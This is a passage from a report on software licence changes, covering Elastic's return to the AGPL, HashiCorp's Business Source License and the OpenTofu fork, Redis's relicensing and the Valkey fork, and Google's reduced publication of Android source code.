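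The result was weaker when judged by the aims of the original announcement. AWS could no longer sell Elastic's later work, but it could still sell a search service derived from Elasticsearch. The licence change also led AWS, which had submitted improvements to Elastic's project, to sponsor a rival one that other companies could use and host freely. Banon told Changelog that no fork had been successful, "including OpenSearch", which he credited to Elastic keeping its code public. Yet OpenSearch was by then more than three years old and powered a commercial service at the largest cloud company, and Foster counts it among the few forks that have lasted.

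Banon also said that the change had done the business no great harm. Use of Elasticsearch kept growing, he said, though Elastic lost some of its most engaged contributors and some companies that use only open-source software. This is the company's own account, but the admission of losses makes it more credible. He was less certain about the decision than his post implied. He told the podcast that he would like to take back the years in which Elasticsearch was not open source, and agreed that a quick ruling on the trademark would probably have made the change unnecessary. If Amazon had used another name from the start, he said, Elastic might have moved from Apache 2.0 to the AGPL, as Grafana had done with its charting tool, which began as a fork of Kibana.

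The AGPL would probably not have achieved as much in 2021. AWS could have kept hosting unmodified versions under the disputed name, and Elastic would have had to rely on the court. By 2024 AWS had its own product to develop and little reason to return to Elasticsearch. Banon said he was no longer worried about anyone hosting Elasticsearch, and he now recommends the AGPL to other companies as "probably good enough protection". That advice may be less reliable for a company whose main rival has not already built a fork.

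He gave commercial reasons for the return too. Developers of generative AI applications were choosing vector databases, which find text or images by similarity of meaning, and he wanted to be able to market Elasticsearch as an open-source one. He also hoped to win back lost contributors. Peter Zaitsev of Percona, who had criticised MongoDB's licence change, was sceptical. In ITPro's *Elastic returns to open source, but can it regain the community's trust?*, he asked whether Elastic was responding to OpenSearch's success and whether it might change the licence again when its needs changed. His first suggestion is closer to Banon's explanation than it sounds, since OpenSearch was an obvious alternative for users who insisted on open source.

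### What a host may do under the AGPL

The return did not fully restore the freedom hosts had before 2021. Upsun, a hosting company, regards the AGPL as compatible with managed services. On that reading, a host may again sell access to Elasticsearch without Elastic's permission, and keep its billing, monitoring and backup systems private. The AGPL gives it no right to use the paid features or to sell the service under Elastic's trademark.

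The main thing a host loses under the AGPL is the ability to keep its improvements private. Suppose a host rewrites part of Elasticsearch to run faster on its own storage machines. Under Apache 2.0, it could keep the changes secret and offer customers a better service than its competitors. Under the AGPL, it must offer the modified source to every customer who uses the service over the network, and any of them may pass it on to a competitor or to Elastic.

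OpenSearch faces a similar obstacle because it cannot copy Elastic's newer code and still offer the combined program under Apache 2.0 alone. Its developers have to write their own versions of whatever Elastic has added since 7.10. Elastic, however, may include OpenSearch's permissively licensed code in Elasticsearch.

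## HashiCorp, 2023: a new licence and a sale to IBM

HashiCorp makes tools for setting up and securing cloud computing, the best known of which is Terraform. In August 2023 it moved them from an open-source licence to one that bars competing commercial use of each release for four years. Unlike MongoDB and Elastic, which had complained about the large cloud companies, HashiCorp counted those companies as partners, and its licence mainly affected smaller firms that sold services around Terraform. Those firms forked Terraform within weeks. In April 2024 IBM agreed to buy HashiCorp.

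### Terraform and the firms that sold services around it

A business that runs software in the cloud needs servers, databases, networks and access rules. Its staff can create these by hand through the cloud provider's website, but this is slow and hard to repeat exactly. With Terraform, they describe what they want in text files. The program compares the description with what already exists, lists the changes needed and makes them once someone approves. Terraform works with all the major clouds through plug-ins written by HashiCorp, the cloud companies and others. According to HashiCorp's annual report for the year to January 2023, 82% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, used HashiCorp products.

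HashiCorp released Terraform in 2014 under the Mozilla Public License 2.0 (MPL), a weak copyleft licence. Anyone who distributes a modified MPL file must share the source of that file, but may combine it with closed code. Like the GPL, the MPL does not require companies to share their changes if they only run the software as a hosted service.

An engineer working alone can run Terraform on a laptop, but a team needs a shared place to run it, a common record of what it has built and control over who may approve changes. HashiCorp sold these features as a hosted service, Terraform Cloud, and as software for customers to run on their own machines. Spacelift, env0 and Scalr sold competing services that ran the free program for their customers, while Gruntwork sold ready-made Terraform code and support.

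### Slowing growth before the change

HashiCorp went public in December 2021 at a valuation of more than $14 billion, according to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about IBM’s HashiCorp acquisition*. In the year to January 2023, its revenue rose 48% to $475.9 million, but it lost $274.3 million.

Growth then slowed. HashiCorp (2023) reported revenue of $138.0 million for the quarter to April, up 37% on a year earlier, and a net loss of $53.3 million. It said it would cut about 8% of its workforce and repeated its aim of breaking even in the second half of the financial year ending in January 2025. It also forecast almost no increase in revenue for the following quarter, and its shares fell steeply in after-hours trading (SiliconANGLE, *Despite earnings beat, soft guidance weighs on HashiCorp’s stock*, 2023). On 31 July the shares closed at $29.61, down from $36.24 a year earlier.

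HashiCorp held about $1.3 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it was in no danger of running out of money. But it had promised investors a profit while its growth was slowing, so it had good reason to seek more revenue from Terraform's many free users and to hinder rivals who served them.

HashiCorp had warned investors in its annual report that its open licences made it relatively easy for competitors to enter its markets. The report's list of main competitors included AWS, Microsoft, Google and IBM, but none of the firms that sold Terraform services. Either HashiCorp did not yet see those firms as a serious threat in March 2023, or it preferred not to draw attention to them.

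### The announcement of 10 August 2023

HashiCorp (2023) announced that future releases of eight products, including Terraform and Vault, which stores passwords and other secrets, would come under the Business Source License (BSL). Most of its code libraries stayed under the Mozilla Public License (MPL), as did the plug-ins it maintained for connecting Terraform to cloud services, so other companies could keep building products that worked with Terraform.

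In the announcement, co-founder and chief technology officer Armon Dadgar wrote that some vendors, which he did not name, used open-source projects for their own commercial goals "without providing material contributions back". He praised HashiCorp's close work with cloud providers and listed MongoDB, Elastic and several other companies that had already restricted their licences. By 2023 a company could present such a change as established practice.

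Dadgar also wrote that HashiCorp spent "tens of millions of dollars" a year on research and development (R&D) for its open-source products. Its total R&D spending was $195.4 million in the latest financial year, so by his figure the open products accounted for about half at most. In Runtime's *HashiCorp closes a door*, he said that, given the other companies' incentives, he did not think "asking them politely is going to change their behavior".

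HashiCorp gave no real notice of the new licence, but it handled the transition better than MongoDB in one respect. It promised to keep issuing critical security fixes for existing versions under the MPL until 31 December 2023, which gave users almost five months to review the new terms. MongoDB had put its fixes under the SSPL immediately.

HashiCorp also conceded that the BSL was not an open-source licence, and said it would call its free versions "community" editions. But in its next annual report, in March 2024, it still told investors that it developed all its products "as open-source projects".

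### How the Business Source License works

The BSL comes from MariaDB, a company that makes a database of the same name. HashiCorp dates the licence to 2013, while Poddar, in *Why did HashiCorp adopt the Business Source License?*, gives 2016. The licence may have been conceived in 2013 and first used in 2016.

The licence is a standard text with a few blanks for the owner to fill in. The standard text lets anyone copy, modify and redistribute the code, and use it for anything other than production, meaning real operations as opposed to testing or development. The owner then sets three terms:

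- The additional use grant says which production uses are allowed, if any.
- The change date is when the restrictions on a version end. It can be no later than four years after that version's first public release under the BSL.
- The change licence is the licence that applies to that version from then on.

HashiCorp's *Business Source License* (2023) allows all production use except hosting or embedding a product to compete with HashiCorp's paid version of it. Each version moves to the Mozilla Public License four years after publication. Anyone who breaks the terms loses their BSL rights to every version of the product, including those they had used properly.

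Suppose HashiCorp had released a new version of Terraform under these terms on 15 August 2023. (In fact, the last MPL version, 1.5.7, came out after that date.) A rival that sells a hosted Terraform service could have read, changed and tested the code that day, shared it under the BSL, and used the new version to manage its own servers. But it would have needed a commercial licence from HashiCorp to let paying customers run that version through its service. Otherwise, it could have kept offering the last MPL version or switched to a different program.

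On 15 August 2027 the MPL would replace the BSL for that version, and the rival could host it and charge for it without permission. But each later version has its own four-year period. A security fix published in March 2025 would stay restricted until March 2029, so a rival that relied on the change date would always be selling software four years out of date. Cloud providers constantly add and change services, which makes old versions of Terraform much less useful, and a four-year delay would matter even more for an AI model.

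Unlike code under the SSPL or the Elastic License, everything HashiCorp has released under the BSL will still become open source on schedule, even if the company closes down or stops publishing code. No BSL version of Terraform has become open source yet, and none can before August 2027 unless HashiCorp brings the date forward.

### What counted as competing

Most users run Terraform only to manage their own systems, and HashiCorp told them from the first day that nothing would change. Businesses that offered infrastructure services had more reason to worry. The original use grant, as reproduced in BMann Consulting's *Business Source License*, barred hosting or embedding that was "competitive with HashiCorp’s products". It did not define "competitive" or "embedded", and it seemed to cover competition with any HashiCorp product, even one unrelated to the code they used.

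In the HashiCorp forum thread *HashiCorp projects changing license to Business Source License v1.1*, a hosting provider that used Terraform and Vault internally asked whether its plan to open those workflows to customers would make it a competitor. Another user noted that some of HashiCorp's reassurances appeared only in its FAQ and not in the licence, including a promise that a customer's existing product would not become a violation if HashiCorp later launched something similar.

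Mitchell (2023), in *HashiCorp’s New Licensing*, made the same criticism, though he called the announcement "a new benchmark for presenting license change". He wrote that anyone copying HashiCorp's approach would have to copy parts of the FAQ along with the licence. He also noted that PolyForm Shield, another non-compete licence, covers what happens if the owner discontinues a product, a case HashiCorp had not addressed.

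During August, HashiCorp added answers to its FAQ confirming that consultants could help clients run the software, and that a company could use Vault to secure a product that competed with Terraform. In mid-October it rewrote the use grant itself. A product now counted as competing only if its maker charged for it, including through paid support, and it overlapped significantly with HashiCorp's paid version of the same program. The new wording also protected products that became competitive only because HashiCorp later added features.

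These changes removed much of the doubt, but "significantly overlaps" is still a matter of judgement. The rewritten licence also refers users to the FAQ for "binding interpretive guidance", and HashiCorp can edit the FAQ. Some of the company's later additions were in its own favour. In February 2024 it wrote that a free service would count as paid if the provider sold general support that covered it. In April it closed off an obvious way around the licence by adding that a rival would be embedding Terraform even if customers supplied their own copy for the service to run.

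### From a manifesto to OpenTofu

On 15 August 2023, a group of users and vendors calling itself OpenTF published a manifesto asking HashiCorp to return Terraform to an open-source licence and keep it there, according to InfoQ's *OpenTF Foundation Released OpenTF Manifesto* (2023). If the company refused, the group would fork the last open-source version and place it in a foundation.

The manifesto called the BSL a "poison pill". Its signatories argued that every business using Terraform now had to wonder whether HashiCorp might regard it as a competitor, and whether the company would reinterpret the licence or change it again. This exaggerated the risk to ordinary users, since the BSL plainly allowed internal use. The worry about future changes was more reasonable, because HashiCorp had just replaced the licence suddenly, and its contributor agreement let it relicense even code that outsiders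 had written.

HashiCorp had not replied by 25 August, and the group announced a fork. env0 (2023) reported that more than 100 companies, 10 projects and 400 individuals had pledged time or resources. The firms with the most to lose made the largest commitments. According to a list on OpenTofu's website, Spacelift and env0 each promised to fund five full-time staff for at least five years, and Scalr promised to fund three staff. Gruntwork promised development work. HashiCorp employed more than 670 people in research and development, far more than the 13 promised for the fork, but they worked on all its products, and the fork needed to maintain only one.

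The Linux Foundation (2023) took in the project under a new name, OpenTofu, on 20 September, six weeks after the licence change. AWS had built and controlled OpenSearch largely by itself, but no company behind OpenTofu was large enough to do the same, and the vendors competed with one another. A neutral foundation let them share the cost without any of them gaining control of the code.

OpenTofu's contribution rules also make another relicensing difficult. Contributors sign a Developer Certificate of Origin, which states that they have the right to submit their code under the project's open licence. Unlike HashiCorp's contributor agreement, the certificate gives no company the right to release contributors' work on other terms. The MPL's copyleft terms are another obstacle.

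### The dispute over copied code

OpenTofu's developers, like OpenSearch's, have to write their own versions of the original product's newer features. On 3 April 2024, HashiCorp sent the project a letter alleging that an OpenTofu developer had copied code from BSL-licensed files and demanding that the project stop using it.

The letter concerned Terraform's "removed" block. Terraform keeps a record of everything it manages, and users can add this block to their files to drop an item from that record. HashiCorp introduced it in Terraform 1.7 at the end of November 2023, and OpenTofu had a similar feature by the end of February 2024, according to prog.world's *HashiCorp accused the OpenTofu community of stealing Terraform code*.

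OpenTofu denied the charge in *Our Response to Hashicorp's Cease and Desist Letter*. It said its developer had adapted older Terraform code that was still under the MPL, and that HashiCorp appeared to have copied the same code for its own version, which would explain why the two looked alike. The project published HashiCorp's letter and a line-by-line account of where the code came from.

In a formal reply on 9 April, a lawyer for OpenTofu (2024) added that the files HashiCorp had attached as evidence were "quite dissimilar". The lawyer said that the project barred BSL code and had rejected some contributions after review, and proposed that each side appoint a contact for future concerns.

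OpenTofu's explanation is plausible, and outsiders could check it because both programs' code is public. But OpenTofu did the analysis itself, and the dispute does not appear to have reached a court. The dispute also exposed a risk for any fork of a source-available product. Anyone can read HashiCorp's newer code, so a developer who writes a similar feature may find it hard to prove that they never read it.

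### The sale to IBM

On 24 April 2024 IBM (2024) announced that it would buy HashiCorp for $35 a share in cash, which valued the business at $6.4 billion after accounting for its cash and debts. The offer was about 43% above the share price two days earlier, before the press reported the talks, but far below HashiCorp's value when it listed. The purchase closed in February 2025, according to PrivSource's *IBM Acquires HashiCorp for $6.4 Billion to Build End-to-End Hybrid Cloud Platform* (2024).

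IBM owns Red Hat, one of the largest open-source software companies, but it has not returned Terraform to an open-source licence. In July 2026 HashiCorp's licence page still showed the October 2023 terms and gave an IBM address for enquiries about other arrangements. Organisations can run the community edition free for their own purposes, but companies that host competing services need a commercial licence.

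HashiCorp may have changed its licence to attract a buyer, since the sale followed so soon afterwards. A buyer would probably pay more for a product that rivals could not freely host. HashiCorp's board began a formal review of its options, including a sale, on 29 October 2023, less than twelve weeks after the company announced the new licence. In the merger proxy, the document sent to shareholders before they voted on the deal, the company said the board had considered a sale "from time to time" before then.

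The same document's fuller account suggests other reasons for the sale. At the October meeting the directors discussed weak sales, larger competitors and the difficulty of investing enough while keeping their promise to become profitable. The share price had fallen by about a third since the end of July, to $19.65. The directors listed many factors in explaining why they recommended the deal, but did not mention the licence. They did mention that large cloud companies could afford to give competing products away. The BSL did little to reduce that threat, because those companies could write their own products.

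In May 2023, before the licence change, the board set up the mergers and acquisitions committee that later oversaw the sale. HashiCorp said it had created the committee to supervise its purchases of other companies, and the board did not ask it to review a sale until October.

The new licence did not attract many bidders for HashiCorp either. The company held talks with or approached 13 companies in its industry, and only IBM made an offer. One of the others withdrew partly because of HashiCorp's "growth profile". IBM first offered $29 a share in February 2024 and raised its bid in stages to $35, while HashiCorp asked for $37 and then $36.

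The proxy's omission of the licence is only weak evidence, because lawyers draft such documents carefully and the directors had no reason to volunteer an unflattering motive. But there is no direct evidence that HashiCorp planned the licence change and the sale together. Slower growth and the promise of profit explain both well enough. Those pressures were public in June 2023 and continued after the licence change, when HashiCorp (2023) reported that revenue growth had fallen to 17% in the quarter to October.

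## Redis, 2018 to 2025: a broken assurance and the loss of outside contributors

Redis makes a database of the same name that is very fast because it keeps its data in a computer's working memory. Websites often use it for temporary data such as login sessions. In March 2024 the company replaced the database's permissive BSD licence with a choice between its own source-available licence and MongoDB's SSPL. Since 2018 it had told users that this would not happen. Engineers at other companies had done much of the recent work on the database, and some of them launched a fork eight days after the change.

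### A company that began as a host

MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp restricted software that they or their founders had created, but the company behind Redis began by selling access to someone else's. Salvatore Sanfilippo, an Italian programmer, started the Redis database in 2009. Brockmeier (2024), in *The race to replace Redis*, recounts that a start-up called Garantia Data began hosting it in early 2013 and considered renaming itself RedisDB. The start-up settled on Redis Labs after Sanfilippo objected, and hired him in 2015 to lead the open-source work. AWS added Redis to its own hosting service in September 2013, so it was competing with the company almost from the start.

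In 2018 Sanfilippo transferred the project's intellectual property and trademark to Redis Labs (Redis, 2021), which dropped "Labs" from its name in 2021. The trademark probably mattered more than the copyright, because anyone could fork the BSD-licensed code but only the company could call its version Redis.

### Restricted add-ons and an open core

The company first restricted its modules, add-ons that give the database extra abilities such as text search. In August 2018 it moved them from the AGPL to Apache 2.0 combined with the Commons Clause, a condition that forbids selling the software itself. The company said it dropped the AGPL because cloud providers could still build hosted services on AGPL code and because some large businesses did not allow their developers to use it.

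Many people thought that the database itself had changed licence. On 22 August, Redis (2018) replied that only the modules had changed licence and that the core database's licence "is BSD and will always remain BSD." Sanfilippo gave a similar assurance on his blog, antirez. He argued that the core was the product of ten years of collective effort and should be as widely available as possible.

The company repeated the assurance when other changes might have worried users:

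- In February 2019 it replaced the Commons Clause with the first version of its own Redis Source Available License, which barred people from using the modules to build products such as databases and search engines. Redis (2019) said the core "is and will always be" under the BSD licence, even though this sometimes hurt its commercial interests.
- In June 2020 Sanfilippo gave up running the project. The company's founders, Bengal and Shoolman (2020), in *Thank You, Salvatore Sanfilippo*, wrote that the core would remain under the BSD licence.
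- In August 2021, when the company changed its name, Kreisman (2021), in *From Our Founders*, told users that Redis "is and will remain BSD licensed".
- In October 2021 it restricted RedisRaft, a related project. Redis (2021) argued that licences of this kind for its other software were what allowed the core to stay under the BSD licence permanently.

In November 2022 the company began offering its modules under a choice of the SSPL or a second version of its own licence. This time Redis (2022) wrote only that the core "remains" under the BSD licence and did not mention the future. Rowan Trollope, the chief executive at the time of the 2024 change, later said that the change followed a year of evaluating alternatives, so the company was probably reconsidering the core's licence by early 2023, though the weaker wording in 2022 may have been accidental.

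### Who controlled the core

Sanfilippo wrote on his blog, antirez, that he had never wanted to be a software maintainer, and he asked two colleagues at the company, Yossi Gottlieb and Oran Agra, to take over. *New Governance for Redis* (Gottlieb and Agra, 2020) proposed a "community-driven" structure in which a small core team would run the project. Gottlieb and Agra added a third company employee, Itamar Haber, and then two outsiders. *Redis Core Team Update* (Gottlieb and Agra, 2020) introduced the outsiders as Madelyn Olson of AWS and Zhao Zhao of Alibaba Cloud, who both worked on their employers' hosted Redis services.

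The company kept control under the new rules. The team was supposed to seek full consensus on major decisions and vote if it could not agree. The company's three members could therefore outvote the other two, and the project leads, Gottlieb and Agra, could also veto any major decision. Redis's governance document did not specify who could change the licence, though Brockmeier thought one would expect the team's mandate to cover that. The company would have won a vote on the licence, but the outside members would at least have known what it was planning.

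DevClass' *One year ago Redis changed its license* reports a talk in which Olson called the change "very unexpected". She learned that she was no longer a maintainer when the company deleted her role from its governance page. She also said that the core team had met in private, often to hear what had already been decided, and that she or Zhao often had to explain the outcome to the community. In 2021 Sanfilippo, by then an adviser to the company, had praised its "effective, transparent governance".

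### The change of 20 March 2024

Redis (2024) announced that version 7.4 and all later versions would be available under either the Redis Source Available License 2.0 (RSALv2) or the SSPL. The SSPL lets a host sell access to the software if it publishes the code behind its service, an option RSALv2 does not offer.

RSALv2 lets anyone use, copy, modify and distribute the software free of charge, with two main limits. Users may not remove licensing or copyright notices, and they may not make the software's functionality available to third parties as a service. The text published by Redis (2022) defines the second limit broadly. It covers:

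- letting outsiders use the software's functions over a network;
- offering a product or service that gets its value entirely or primarily from the software;
- offering a product or service that does the software's main job for users.

A user who breaks the terms loses the licence, but gets it back by stopping within 30 days of a notice from the company. A further breach ends the licence permanently.

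RSALv2 allows an online shop to use Redis 7.4 to store the contents of customers' baskets, because the customers are using the shop and not the database. A web-hosting firm that gives every customer a Redis database would breach the licence, even if it had not modified the software and charged nothing extra. It could choose the SSPL instead, buy a commercial licence or stay on version 7.2. It could not wait for version 7.4 to become open source under RSALv2 because that licence, unlike HashiCorp's, sets no date for this.

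The company's FAQ described a narrower ban on "competitive offerings", meaning products sold to third parties that overlapped significantly with the company's own paid products. RSALv2 contains no such test, so a free service for outsiders could breach the licence even though it fell outside the FAQ's description. Redis also assured businesses in the FAQ that they could keep using an existing version if it later launched a competing product, but the licence does not mention this. HashiCorp had faced the same complaint seven months earlier and responded by rewriting its licence. Redis was reusing a text it had written for its modules in 2022.

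The company treated users of older versions more generously than MongoDB had. It promised to keep publishing critical security fixes for those versions under the BSD licence until it released version 9.0.

### How the company explained itself

In its announcement, the company did not mention its earlier assurance that the core's licence would never change. It referred to "our desire to maintain the BSD license", but said that maintaining open-source, source-available and commercial editions at the same time was holding the product back. In its FAQ, it admitted that Redis would no longer be open source and described such licence changes as a natural part of how many open-source projects evolve. It did not explain in either document why it had given the assurance, whereas Elastic had added a footnote to its old promise. RedMonk, a firm of software analysts, describes how this view of licence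 changes became normal, with each relicensing making the next one easier. Redis had contributed to this by restricting its modules in 2018, two months before MongoDB's change.

The company's main complaint was that most commercial sales of Redis went through the largest cloud providers. In ITPro's *Redis insists license changes were the “only way to compete with Amazon and Google”*, Redis's marketing chief, Keith Messick, said that a large US company had recently discovered it had been using Redis for years but paying Google for it. He also compared the new terms to the licence for Llama, Meta's family of AI models, which he described as open source for everyone except companies like Google and Amazon.

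The company also said the change would simplify the product. It had been putting new features into modules, bundled with the core in a separate edition called Redis Stack, and it wanted to combine everything in one program. It could have done this under the BSD licence, but it had kept the modules separate because hosts could take anything in the core for free. The new licence was necessary only if the company wanted to merge the features without giving them to hosts.

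The company's claim that it had sponsored "the bulk of development" was also misleading, because outsiders had done much of the recent work. Brockmeier found that an engineer at the Chinese technology company Tencent had made nearly a quarter of the changes since version 7.0. The claim may be true over the project's whole history, as Agra is its second most active contributor after Sanfilippo. Outsiders had done so much of the recent work partly because the company focused on modules. When Sanfilippo returned in late 2024, he wrote on antirez that the company had previously had an incentive to leave the core "in maintenance mode" and put new developments elsewhere.

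The company did not need these outsiders' permission to change the licence, because the existing BSD licence allowed it. In *Redis is no longer free software*, an LWN discussion, DeVault (2024) blamed a contributor agreement, as he had in Elastic's case. He conceded the point when another reader pointed out that Redis had never required one for the core. From March 2024 the company required an agreement from anyone who wanted to contribute.

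### Valkey

Olson began a fork within days, working with Zhao and other former contributors under the temporary name "placeholderkv". She said it was not an AWS project and that she was trying to preserve continuity for the community. On 28 March the Linux Foundation (2024) announced that it would host the fork as Valkey, with support from AWS, Google Cloud, Oracle, Ericsson and Snap. Valkey started from Redis 7.2.4 and kept the BSD licence.

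Valkey's backers also had a commercial motive, since AWS, Google and Alibaba could keep selling similar services without paying Redis. DevClass noted that Olson left this out of her talk. Her account is compatible with that motive, because she had persuaded AWS to let her work on Redis full-time on the grounds that it was good for AWS's customers, and the same reasoning applied to Valkey.

Redis differed from Elastic and HashiCorp because the people who left had helped run the project. AWS had submitted changes to Elasticsearch but had not helped lead it, and the firms behind OpenTofu mainly sold services around Terraform. In both cases the original company kept the staff who did most of the work. Valkey's founders included two of the five members of the Redis core team, along with active contributors from Ericsson and Google. They already knew the code and had a list of planned features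 to continue with. Redis kept its own employees but lost almost all its regular outside contributors. Foster found no comparable drop at Elastic or HashiCorp.

Valkey's founders also tried to prevent any single company from taking control again. By spring 2025 the project had six maintainers, from Amazon, Google, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Ericsson. They tried to work in public as much as possible, and scheduled meetings so that members in China could attend.

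Users could also move to other forks. Snap owned KeyDB, which developers had started in 2019 for technical reasons, but it lacked many newer features. DeVault launched Redict under a copyleft licence. The Stack's *Battle of the Redis forks begins* quotes Olson as saying that she wanted to keep investing heavily in new features, which she did not see as Redict's main aim. She later offered to collaborate with the project.

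Not every large host joined Valkey. Microsoft reached an agreement with Redis to include new versions in its hosted service, Azure Cache for Redis. Two days before the licence change, it had announced Garnet, its own open-source program that works with many Redis applications. Microsoft therefore had a replacement in development if the agreement became too expensive.

### The founder's return and the AGPL

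Sanfilippo rejoined the company in late 2024 as an "evangelist" who would connect it with users and propose new features. He wrote that he had approached the company himself and was receiving a normal salary and stock options. He had given his own assurance about the BSD licence in 2018, but he did not condemn the change. He said the decision had not been his, that he could understand it, and that users had received 12 years of BSD code. He doubted that licensing was the main cause of the split with the community.

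He nevertheless argued for the AGPL inside the company. In a later post on his blog, antirez, he wrote that colleagues had long been discussing the licence and that many already preferred the AGPL to the SSPL. He thought the SSPL had failed in practice because neither the Open Source Initiative nor the wider software community accepted it as open. He also wanted his own new feature, which stores and searches the numerical vectors that AI applications use, to be open source. The day after the switch, he added there that the AGPL's main advantage was that people understood it.

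On 1 May 2025 the company added the AGPL as a third licence option, starting with Redis 8. Trollope (2025), in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license*, wrote that the 2024 change had "achieved our goal—AWS and Google now maintain their own fork", but acknowledged that it had also "hurt our relationship with the Redis community".

The first statement is hard to reconcile with the announcement of March 2024. The company said then that cloud providers could offer new versions after agreeing terms, and that those agreements would support the services they already sold. Microsoft agreed, but AWS and Google left and took their engineers with them. The fork did stop AWS and Google from selling the company's later work without paying for it, so Trollope could reasonably count it as a partial success. But the company had also presented the licence change as a way to make cloud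 providers pay.

Redis 8 includes the search and other features that the company once kept in restricted modules, and these are now under the AGPL too. In 2018 the company rejected the AGPL for its modules because the licence did not stop cloud providers from hosting them. The licence still allowed this in 2025, but by then AWS and Google had Valkey and little reason to return to Redis. AWS was in a similar position with OpenSearch when Elastic added the AGPL eight months earlier.

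The new arrangement also suits a company that sells software. *Re-relicensing to open source explained* (Riehle, 2025) calls it a "triple licensing strategy", which combines a paid licence, a non-compete licence that encourages adoption and a strong copyleft licence. A business whose policy forbids the AGPL can use Redis free under RSALv2, and one that insists on open-source software can choose the AGPL. A hosting provider that wants to keep its modifications private has to pay.

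Redis is still using this approach to attract AI developers. Its website now promotes software that supplies data to AI agents, and Sanfilippo describes himself as a developer at the company in *Control the ideas, not the code*, a post on his blog, antirez, apparently written in 2026. The return to open source did not reunite Redis with Valkey. Redis can take code from Valkey, but Valkey cannot take new code from Redis and keep its permissive licence, as is also the case with Elasticsearch and its fork, OpenSearch.

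## Android: less openness under the same licence

Google has made Android, its phone operating system, less open without changing the licence, as happened with Puppet. It still publishes most of the code under Apache 2.0, but since March 2025 it has done so later and less often, and has left out files that outsiders had been using to run Android on Google's Pixel phones.

### Published code and contracted services

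Google calls the published code the Android Open Source Project, or AOSP. Manufacturers build their own versions of Android on it, such as Samsung's One UI, as Android Authority explained in *Google will develop the Android OS fully in private, and here's why* (2025). The main exception to the Apache licence is the kernel, which connects the software to the hardware. Android's kernel is a version of the Linux kernel, which is under the GPL.

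Google's own apps and services, known as Google Mobile Services, are not part of AOSP. They include the Play app store and Play Services, a closed component that many apps rely on. Manufacturers license them from Google by contract. According to Android Authority, companies with such a contract can also see Google's internal branch, the private copy of the code where it develops future versions of Android.

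Google can therefore make AOSP less useful without changing its licence, by placing functions in the closed layer. Holwerda (2026), in *Google takes next big leap in killing AOSP*, wrote that the company had done this for years, steadily moving more of the system into components such as Play Services. He considers AOSP alone unusable for 99% of smartphone users. Holwerda is a harsh critic of Google and the figure is rhetorical, but users do depend on the closed layer. Rudra (2026), in *GrapheneOS Accuses Google of Kneecapping Android Partners With Pixel Exclusives*, reported that many banking apps need Play Services and that some reject devices Google has not certified.

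### The withheld tablet version of 2011

Google has never developed Android entirely in public. According to the Android Open Source Project's older documentation, Google built each new version privately so that manufacturers and app developers could concentrate on the current one. Google also held other companies' confidential information and wanted to secure intellectual property protection before revealing features. Google acknowledged that many contributors disagreed with this approach.

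Outsiders usually received the source a few months after device makers did, according to a Businessweek report quoted by MacDailyNews (2011). In March 2011 Google broke with this practice by withholding the source of Android 3.0, or Honeycomb, which it had designed for tablets. Google said it would publish the code once Honeycomb was ready for other devices (Los Angeles Times, *Google delays delivering Android Honeycomb for open source*, 2011). Andy Rubin, who ran Android, said his team had made "design tradeoffs" to ship the tablet on time and had not considered what phones would need. Large manufacturers such as Samsung and HTC had the code in the meantime (Droid Life, *Google Not Releasing Honeycomb Source for a While*).

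In April, Rubin wrote that the "temporary delay does not represent a change in strategy" (Los Angeles Times, *Google defends its openness for Android*, 2011). A month later he said that Google would not open Honeycomb on its own, because its phone functions were badly broken, but would publish its features as part of the next version (Slashdot, *Android Honeycomb Will Not Be Open Sourced*). Google did go on publishing Android, so it kept to its stated strategy more closely than to its promise about Honeycomb. The licence allowed Google to withhold the code, much as an AI developer that has released one model's weights may keep the next model private.

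### From private development to two releases a year

On 26 March 2025, Android Authority reported that Google would move all Android development to its internal branch the following week. Google already developed most of the system there, but it had built some parts in public, including the Bluetooth software and the tools that assemble Android from its source code. Outsiders had been able to watch changes to these parts as engineers made them, but after the move they would see them only when Google published a release. From 27 March, the Android Open Source Project advised developers to work from the latest release instead of the public development branch.

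Google's reason was that keeping its public and internal branches in sync took time. Android Authority gave the example of a developer adding an accessibility setting to the end of a list. The list was a different length in each branch, so the addition caused a merge conflict, which software could not resolve automatically. Many other changes caused similar conflicts. Google promised to keep publishing the source code of each new version.

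It published Android 16 in June 2025, but without several things that it had supplied for years. Android Authority's *AOSP isn't dead, but Google just landed a huge blow* (2025) listed them:

- the device trees for Pixel phones, which are files describing a phone's hardware so that developers can build a working system for it;
- the latest Pixel drivers, the programs that operate individual hardware parts;
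- the history of changes to the Pixel kernel, which Google had collapsed into a single entry.

Some developers feared that Google was about to end AOSP. Seang Chau, Google's vice-president for the Android platform, replied that "AOSP is NOT going away". He said the project needed a reference device independent of any particular hardware, including Google's, so Google would use Cuttlefish, a virtual phone that runs on a PC. Google had no duty to supply the missing items, and few other phone makers supplied them for their own phones.

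Google next delayed the source code for Android itself. It shipped Android 16's first Quarterly Platform Release (QPR1) to Pixels in September 2025 but did not publish the source until two months later, according to heise's *Android* (2026). Before that release, it had typically published source within days of updating Pixels.

On 6 January 2026 Google made longer waits for Android source code official, saying it would publish only in the second and fourth quarters of each year instead of with all four quarterly releases (Android Authority, *Google will now only release Android source code twice a year*, 2026). In a notice on its website, the Android Open Source Project (AOSP) said the change would fit its development model and "ensure platform stability for the ecosystem". A Google spokesperson told Android Authority that the schedule would simplify development by leaving fewer branches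 to manage, and that the company's commitment to AOSP was unchanged. Monthly security patches would continue separately.

Google also made the Pixel kernel source harder to get. In August 2026, *Google is making it harder to build custom ROMs for Pixel phones* (Keverenge, 2026) reported a complaint from GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android. GrapheneOS said that Google had replaced public downloads with a request form, and that developers then waited weeks for a link to the files. *GrapheneOS Isn't Happy With Google Over Pixel's Widening Head Start* (Rudra, 2026) reported that in September GrapheneOS received source it had requested more than two weeks earlier. Google has a legal duty to provide this source because the GPL covers it, unlike AOSP's Apache-licensed code. Whether a delay of weeks breaches that duty is disputed.

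### Whether the 2026 releases came on time

Google has kept to its new schedule. It released Android 17 on 16 June (Brome, 2026, *Android 17 is Here*) and said on the Android Developers Blog (2026) that the source was available at the same time. By 4 December it had also released the fourth-quarter source, for Android 17 QPR2. Keverenge (2026), in *Google releases Android 17 QPR2 source code*, described this as the first full release since June and expected the next in the second quarter of 2027, with Android 18.

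Even though Google kept to its schedule, outsiders got the source code well after Pixel owners got the updates. QPR1 reached Pixels on 15 September (GrapheneOS, 2026), and its source followed about eleven weeks later. QPR2 reached Pixels on 10 November, according to *Android 17 QPR2 is here* (Bonggolto, 2026), and its source followed more than three weeks later.

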